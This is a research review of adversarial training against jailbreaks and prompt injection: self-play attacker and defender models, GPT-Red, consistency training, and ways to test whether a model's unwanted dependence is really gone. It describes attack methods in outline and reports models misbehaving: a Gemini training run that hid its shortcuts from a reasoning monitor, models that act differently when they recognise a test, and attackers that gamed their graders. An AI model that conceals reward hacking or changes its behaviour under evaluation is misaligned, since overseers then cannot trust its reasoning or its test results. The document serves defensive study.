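In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, the attacker receives a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The attacker and the defender each reason privately before they answer, and the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A separate classifier then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.

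The defender gains one reward for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses it for the reverse. If each reward is worth 1 point, the defender gains 2 points for refusing a harmful prompt and loses 2 for giving a harmful answer to it. It gains 2 points for answering a harmless prompt and none for refusing it. The attacker gets the opposite of each score. Half of the seeds are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything does badly.

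OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, works against agents that use tools. Each round of its training has five steps:

1. The training system picks a task for the defender, a place where an outsider could insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It tests drafts on the defender, sometimes seeing everything the defender did in response, and submits one final attack.
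3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack inserted. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step matters because the easiest way for an attacker to win is often to cheat. If the attacker could rewrite the user's own message, the agent would be right to follow the new instruction, and training would teach it to disobey its user. Wallace and colleagues therefore let the attacker edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. For jailbreaks, they also reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. Their attackers still often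 cheated by exploiting ambiguities in the defender's rules, which led the grader to mark reasonable answers as failures.

The defender's reward for finishing its task has the same purpose as the harmless seeds in Self-RedTeam. Both discourage the model from resisting attacks by becoming useless. For example, an agent that never opened an email would be immune to instructions in emails, but it couldn't do any task that required reading them.

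Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of their game. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the reward model rates every response as safe. The proof assumes a refusal always scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt led to a response with a negative score, the attacker could send it every time and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist.

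The guarantee depends on an attacker that would find any dangerous prompt. A real attacker learns only from the prompts it writes, so training can converge while dangerous prompts remain untried. The proof also assumes the reward model is correct, so a harmful response that the reward model wrongly rates as safe would not count against the defender.

### A live attacker compared with fixed attacks

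Liu and colleagues also trained defenders with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, to test whether the attacker needs to keep learning. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 14B. For the last two columns, they mixed ordinary conversations answered by the original model into the training data to preserve its writing quality.

| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, with ordinary data | Self-play, with ordinary data |
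|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
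| Win rate on general instructions | 36.9% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play did better on nearly every attack test except DAN, a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, where the two versions with ordinary data tied. Some of the advantage may come from extra training, because self-play produced 50% more training examples and took 44% to 48% longer. With ordinary data added, the two methods took about the same time on a Llama model, and the WildJailbreak gap in the table narrows from 24 points to 13.

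The defenders were still far from invariant after self-play. An attack planned over several turns of conversation succeeded against the three Qwen models 76% to 88% of the time before self-play and 62% to 80% afterward.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training on Llama 3.1 8B. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful responses, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92% to 0.4%. With self-play, the share was 95%. Latent adversarial training is hard to tune, and the model may have refused nearly everything because of poor training settings, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods perform at their best.

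### Two models that take turns

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) instead trains two separate models in alternation, updating one for ten steps while the other stays frozen. Its algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

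A language model judges how far each response achieves the attacker's harmful goal:

$$A = \frac{a\,(c + d)}{200}$$

Here $a$ measures how well the response matches the goal, $c$ how harmful it is and $d$ how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. An off-topic answer scores close to zero however detailed it is. The attacker's reward is $A$ plus a bonus for coherent prompts that stick to the goal. The defender's reward is $1 - A$ on harmful goals and a separate helpfulness score on harmless requests.

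Here too, the attacker and the defender both needed rules to keep them from exploiting the reward. The attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt that would make the defender answer it, so prompts with signs of this earned no bonus. The defender earned nothing if it replied to an English request in a non-Latin script, because that could cause the judge to score the reply wrongly.

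Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained the attacker alone before training it against the defender. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If every attempt in a group fails completely, all the attempts get the same score and the attacker learns nothing from them. Gradient reversal has a similar problem when its classifier is too confident.

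The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B after different kinds of co-training. AdvGame is an earlier method that also trains two separate models, but learns from comparisons between pairs of responses.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
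| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| Microsoft, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

AdvGame's defender resisted the most attacks but refused more harmless requests. Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust than training against the smaller one, though each result comes from a single run.

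The ranking of Self-RedTeam is doubtful. Bullwinkel and colleagues took its figures from the AdvGame paper, and some differ widely from those Liu and colleagues report for the same base model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DAN attacks succeeded only 22.2% of the time and the model answered 96.0% of harmless requests, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more often, at 48.9%. Such large differences between evaluations of one method make it hard to say which kind of co-training is best.

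Earlier work on AdvGame found GRPO unstable for co-training, but every run in the Microsoft study was stable. In a test with three runs per setting, switching between the models after every step instead of every ten hardly changed the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks (22.9% against 21.8%). Skipping the attacker's head start raised the success rate to 32.1%, but the standard deviation across those runs was 17 percentage points.

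### Why attackers run out of ideas

An attacker can lack variety even when training is stable. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that theirs settled on a few strategies and nearly always presented the harmful request as research for a work of fiction. They think this lack of variety explains why the defender remained weak against DAN, whose jailbreaks look quite different.

The attacker's reward encourages it to settle on one framing. If one framing works 80% of the time and another 70%, the attacker gets the most reward by always using the first. Once the defender learns to resist the first framing, the attacker should switch to the second, but it can learn to do so only if it still tries the second occasionally. If the chance of trying it has fallen to 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts will include it. The defender then looks robust during training but has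 had no practice against the second framing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to make attacks more varied, using attackers trained alone against a frozen GPT-4.1. The first rewards the attacker for being less certain about its next word. This made the attacks slightly more varied but cut their success rate from 84% to 73%, and a stronger setting made the attacker incoherent. The second adjusts each update to keep that uncertainty steady, and it changed neither the success rate nor the most common strategy. Both methods act on word choice, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. The paper suggests rewarding new strategies directly.

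Liu and colleagues found that an attacker uses more varied tactics when the defender trains alongside it. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. This does not contradict the Microsoft results, since the controlled tests of diversity there also used a fixed defender. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that an attacker used a narrow range of tactics in co-training as well, so training the defender too may not be enough to keep attacks varied.

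In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also often saw the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. They reduced this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. To check for variety, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other defenders. Many of the attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to its target. This shows that training against many defenders can produce varied attacks, but the comparison with a single defender rests on the preliminary runs.

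### Scaling self-play at OpenAI

GPT-Red is the largest published use of self-play for safety. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. They adapted the production models' own training tasks, such as browsing, coding and reading email, by adding a place for an attack to each.

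Earlier controlled experiments with a smaller defender and direct injections compared three attackers: a frozen model prompted to write attacks, a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and a model trained by self-play. The defender facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

The same experiments help to rule out endless cycling. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. If the two sides had been going in circles, as in the $xy$ game, later attackers would have lost the attacks that worked on earlier defenders and failed against them. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender and worse against others.

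The finished attacker, GPT-Red, also did well on new tasks. It was tested on a copy of a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents with indirect injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

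### What GPT-5.6 trained on

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in this game. GPT-Red did not learn from GPT-5.6's defences, so by the definitions used here, the production step is closer to data augmentation (adding altered examples to the training data) than to a minimax method.

OpenAI's attacker models and production models adapt to each other between releases, over months instead of training steps. OpenAI trained earlier red-teaming models and used their attacks on each new production model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5.

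It is unclear how much robustness OpenAI lost by using a frozen attacker, because no experiment compares a live GPT-Red with a frozen one on the same production model. Training against a live attacker worked better in the controlled runs, but the frozen attackers in those runs had only been prompted, whereas GPT-Red had already been trained through self-play.

The three studies also do not compare self-play with a consistency penalty. This comparison would be easy to set up for indirect injections, because the original email or web page can serve as the clean version of each attacked input. Developers could use the same attacks for both methods, and the penalty would train the agent to respond to the altered version as it does to the original.

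### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

Fixed tests had stopped being informative before GPT-5.6 appeared. On one set of known injections in connected apps, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 64.9% for GPT-5.1, 97.1% for GPT-5.2, 99.8% for GPT-5.4, and 100% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. GPT-Red still found attacks that worked on GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's perfect score on known attacks did not mean that it ignored injected instructions in general.

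In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and left agentic coding out of the training entirely. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out set and 89% in the best one. Its robustness therefore carried over to new tasks and stronger attacks, but unevenly. Grading errors also kept some scores below 100%.

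In the copy of the public competition, GPT-Red could attack GPT-5.6 directly and adjust its attempts, fewer than 4% of which succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports attack success rates in OpenAI's indirect injection tests of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest model in the family. Direct injections succeeded against Sol only 0.05% of the time.

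These are averages per attempt, so a low figure does not mean that an attacker who tries repeatedly will fail. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 44% of the time. Repeated attempts on one task are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

The tests also show only a limited kind of invariance. GPT-5.6 usually doesn't carry out an instruction that GPT-Red can find while editing one message or a few files, but the tests don't establish that the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same, or that the agent would resist an attacker who controlled several sources at once. The scenarios were new, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same model that tested it.

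The attacks people wrote for the original competition are a less closely related test. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent failure was a grading mistake. But these attacks were written against older models, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

The improvement did not extend to jailbreaks that develop over several turns, against which the system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as recent predecessors. GPT-Red had spent less of its training on jailbreaks and on attacks with several turns, so this result would be expected if the defender mainly learns to resist the kinds of attack its attacker trains on.

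OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not become robust simply by refusing legitimate requests. A full test of whether the model ignores only unwanted instructions would also include files whose instructions the user wants the agent to follow, such as a program's installation guide.

### Outside attacks and GPT-6 Astra

The most independent evidence comes from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public competition, though it is not entirely independent because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes co-wrote the competition's paper. In the competition, 464 red-teamers made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that none of the models "came out clean".

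Gray Swan later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. OpenAI had continued to train Astra against an automated red-teamer. The table compares these results with GPT-Red's, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test with indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
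| Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra is more robust than Sol on both tests, but the improvement is 18-fold against GPT-Red and only about threefold against the outside attacks. The tests count attempts differently, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% per attempt against Sol and 0.6% against Astra, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. On this rough conversion, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the outside attacks against Sol but less often against Astra, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular. However, the scenarios differ, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement on its test may come from the safeguards rather than adversarial training.

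Astra's results on jailbreaks are more encouraging about generalisation. Astra did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra also refused at a high rate on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from another held-out attacker. However, OpenAI chose or built all of these attackers itself.

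## Tests of whether the dependence is gone

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's fixed test sets, yet GPT-Red found other attacks that worked. GPT-Red's attacks were *adaptive*, meaning it optimised them against the finished, defended model. Most of the evidence for consistency training comes from prompts that researchers prepared beforehand, so the results may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

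### Adversarial logit pairing

Image recognition had a well-known case of this problem in 2018. An image classifier computes one logit for each class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the difference between the logits $f(x_i)$ for an image and the logits $f(\tilde x_i)$ for a slightly altered copy:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2$$

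The penalty's form is fixed, but the method still has an adversary, as TRADES does, because an attack on the current network produces each altered copy. Kannan and colleagues proposed two penalties that have no adversary and take less computation. *Clean logit pairing* makes the logits of two randomly chosen images similar, even if the images belong to different classes. *Logit squeezing* makes all the logits small.

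"Adversarial Logit Pairing" tests the method it is named after on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, took at most ten gradient steps, and tried to make the network predict a particular wrong class. The network classified 27.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 3.9% after adversarial training without the logit-pairing penalty.

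Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network for up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the target class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figure came from other networks, which they had not released. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the stronger attack.

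Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks on this network needed more steps than attacks on an undefended one, but were just as successful in the end. The loss around each image was sometimes bumpier, which slows attacks that follow the gradient. Training had made the harmful changes harder to find, but the network was still sensitive to them.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) then tested all three penalties on smaller datasets. They compared a standard attack with a stronger one that took larger steps, ran longer and started from many random points. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under the standard attack, then under the stronger one.

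| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 3.9%, 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4%, 4.1% | 2.8%, 0% | 12.2%, 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6%, 5.0% | 27.0%, 1.7% | 12.8%, 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0%, 88.9% | 23.6%, 10.7% | 17.2%, 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2%, 88.0% | 16.0%, 6.7% | 25.5%, 16.3% |

The two penalties without an adversary lost nearly all of their apparent robustness. Adversarial logit pairing kept most of it on the digits, less than half on CIFAR-10 and almost none on Tiny ImageNet. Searching for altered copies during training therefore seems to have helped, but it wasn't always enough. TRADES also combines a penalty with a search, yet a much longer attack barely reduced its accuracy, so the form of the objective alone doesn't predict whether a defence will remain robust.

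The number of starting points mattered because attacks on some images succeeded from only a small fraction of them. If one start in 2,000 leads to a successful attack, a single start will almost always fail, but at least one of 10,000 starts will succeed 99% of the time. An attack that fails gives only an upper limit on the model's robustness, and a weak attack can put that limit far too high.

### A trained attacker against ACT and BCT

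In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell ran this kind of test on consistency training in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They trained five open reasoning models to ignore prompt injections, using the same pairs of prompts for ACT and BCT. Each pair has a clean prompt, which contains a task and some text to work on, and a wrapped prompt, which adds an injected instruction to the text.

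BCT's recorded answers included the original model's reasoning. ACT typically had only about six shared tokens to match, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's response. Both methods also trained on harmless prompts to limit the loss of ordinary abilities.

BCT looked better than ACT against fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after BCT and 29.6% after ACT, compared with 41.3% before either. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. On AlpacaFarm, a different benchmark where BCT had also done better against fixed attacks, the trained attackers succeeded on 57.4% of examples after BCT and 37.0% after ACT.

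The table shows AlpacaFarm results for all five models. Figures for fixed attacks are averages per attempt. Figures for the trained attacker are the share of new examples on which at least one of its eight attempts succeeded.

| Model | Fixed, ACT | Fixed, BCT | Trained, no defence | Trained, ACT | Trained, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
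| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

Results on Qwen3 8B show how misleading fixed attacks can be. After BCT, fixed attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded on 94.4% of examples. The second figure counts the best of eight attempts, but that explains little of the rise, since eight independent attempts with a 2.5% chance each would succeed at least once only 18% of the time.

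ACT's advantage has two exceptions. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was slightly more robust, though the difference is within the margin of error. BCT also cut the model's accuracy on tasks without injections from 69.6% to 6.7%, and settings that kept the model useful made it less robust to the trained attacker. On Gemma 4, neither method worked against the trained attacker, although both had nearly eliminated the fixed attacks. A second table gives slightly different figures for these two models, with 41.7% for BCT on Phi-4-reasoning and 100% for both methods on Gemma 4.

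Even the trained attacker didn't find the worst case. On GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, it broke about 35% of examples in eight attempts, counting both new examples and those it had trained on, while the fixed attacks succeeded 39% of the time on average. A real attacker would have done better with a fixed attack, so the 20-point gap between ACT and BCT may overstate ACT's advantage. A better measure would count an example as broken if any attack, fixed or trained, succeeds on it.

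### The cost in usefulness

ACT made GPT-OSS-20B more robust but reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks from 88.8% to 72.1%, while BCT reduced it only to 86.0%. The model's MMLU score fell from 83.1% to 74.9% after ACT and to 72.4% after BCT.

Shah and colleagues also checked whether the model still did the user's task under attack. With BCT, it ignored the injection and completed the task in at least one of eight attempts on 68.5% of examples. With ACT, it did so on 39.8%, the same as the undefended model.

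With ACT, all eight attacks failed on 63% of examples, but the model completed the user's task at least once on only 39.8%. So on at least 23% of examples, the model resisted every attack but never did what the user asked. These figures are rough because a small language model judged whether each response completed the task, but they show that a low attack success rate doesn't mean the model behaves as if the injection were absent.

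### Jailbreaks and replaced reasoning

Shah and colleagues also trained the models against jailbreaks, where ACT did better overall. Their trained attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request.

| Model | No defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% |

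ACT lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, and BCT lowered them by at most 2.4. MMLU doesn't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, as Gemini did after BCT in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues.

In those experiments, BCT was much better than ACT at stopping jailbreaks, but the models answered without reasoning first and faced only fixed attacks. Shah and colleagues suspected that BCT teaches a reasoning model a safe line of reasoning, and that its refusals then depend on that reasoning. To test this, they replaced the defended model's reasoning with text from the undefended model that concluded in favour of complying.

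After this replacement, the models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while most of those trained with BCT complied. The result supports their explanation. With ACT, the decision to refuse seems to come from activations computed before the reasoning starts.

They also found that ACT's effect on Qwen3 8B lay largely along one direction in the activations. Adding this direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT-trained model made it comply again. Of the other four models, only the second Qwen model showed this as clearly. In the two Qwen models, at least, ACT had not removed the ability to give harmful answers, and someone who can edit the activations could make the models give them again.

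### When a penalty removes only the signs

A developer can also look for dependence in what the model writes, for instance by checking whether its reasoning mentions a shortcut or a test. This works only if the model's writing reflects what its behaviour depends on, and training can change one without the other.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts unintentionally affected a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

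*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is a fall in the frequency of words related to cheating. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common. A monitor that counted the words would therefore have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

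If those features track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in wording came from the model discussing shortcuts less.

The accident involved one small training run that was not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

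A model can lower a penalty on certain words by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the words. If it only leaves out the words, it keeps the reward from the shortcut. The same applies to an adversary that reads only the reasoning, because the model can remove evidence of the shortcut from its reasoning and still use the shortcut.

### Type hints in models that recognise tests

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, also studied this separation, using a model they trained to behave differently when tested. They chose a harmless behaviour that is easy to count. The model adds *type hints* (optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a function expects) more often when it recognises a test.

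The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it used type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and that a particular cue always meant a test. They then had it attempt coding tasks in test settings and trained it to use type hints there. They wanted to imitate how a model might come to behave differently during tests without anyone directly programming it to.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models with the same habit to check whether the behaviour depended on the model mentioning that it was being tested. They resampled parts of the model's reasoning until their detector found no such mention, then compared the code written in the test and non-test settings. One model, based on Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often under test, and a smaller model based on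 Qwen3.5 used them 65.3 points more often.

Resampling changes the model's text but not its weights. The experiment therefore shows that these models could react to being tested without mentioning it, but not what would happen if a developer trained them not to mention tests. Such training could also remove the reaction if that reaction depended on the reasoning. If the model reacts to the cue directly, the training would only hide the reaction.

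Even without such training, a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored 3,000 responses from each of six models to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness, and most of the rest had only weak or ambiguous signs. Clear statements of awareness appeared in at most 0.2% of responses. At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 500 responses would contain no clear statement 37% of the time, even if training had changed nothing.

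A more direct test changes whether the model treats a conversation as an evaluation, and counts its behaviour separately from any mention of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* adds a sentence to the prompt stating that the conversation is an evaluation, is not an evaluation, or is deployment. It then counts how often the model writes a particular marker symbol and how often it mentions being tested. Hua and colleagues instead added a direction to the model's activations, computed from the original model before its special training. This made the model write code during tests as it would in deployment.

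### What the different tests can establish

Researchers test for remaining dependence in five main ways. A positive result is usually easier to interpret than a negative one.

| Test | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New probe on the finished model | The activations contain the feature, but the model may not use it | Another layer, token or type of probe might still reveal it |
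| New types and positions of cue | Training covered only some forms of the cue | Cues that nobody tried may still work |
| Causal patching | The behaviour depends on the patched activations | The dependence may take another route |
| Adaptive attack | The unwanted behaviour can still occur | A stronger attacker may succeed |
| Retraining | The behaviour returns easily under that training | Other data or longer training may restore it |

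**Probes.** Montoya and colleagues trained their probes only on tasks other than coding, so the probes couldn't rely on quirks of the coding tasks. They then used the probes to tell test from deployment in coding responses that didn't mention testing. The probes scored an AUC of 0.81 on the Nemotron model and 0.71 on the Qwen model. The gap in behaviour was about nine times as large in the Qwen model despite its lower AUC, so a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the behaviour depends on the feature.

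Tests with **new cues** measure behaviour directly, but their results apply only to the kinds of prompt sampled. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts produces the unwanted behaviour, one can be 95% confident that its rate on such prompts is below 1%. This doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in them. Gupta and colleagues' results show why the sample should vary the cue's position and include both correct and misleading cues.

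**Patching** is the only one of the five tests that shows where in the network the dependence is. It usually needs a clean version of each prompt, so it works better for an added opinion than for an unknown trigger. Overwriting activations can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the feature. A control that patches other parts of the same layers, like the random attention heads in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, helps rule this out.

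**Adaptive attacks** are the most relevant test when someone will try to break the model. Their results depend on what the attacker can see and how many attempts they get. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the model's gradients, and they warn that such attackers might evade both defences. An adaptive test should also measure whether the model still performs its intended task.

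**Retraining** can mean either of two tests. One is further training on ordinary data, which checks whether the improvement lasts. It mostly did when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on instructions after BCT. The other is training on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour, which checks how much of it remains hidden in the model. This second test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour, because enough examples could teach it to any model. If the treated model relearns a backdoor from ten examples and the comparison model needs a thousand, the defence probably suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Shah and colleagues leave open how models trained with ACT or BCT would behave after further fine-tuning.
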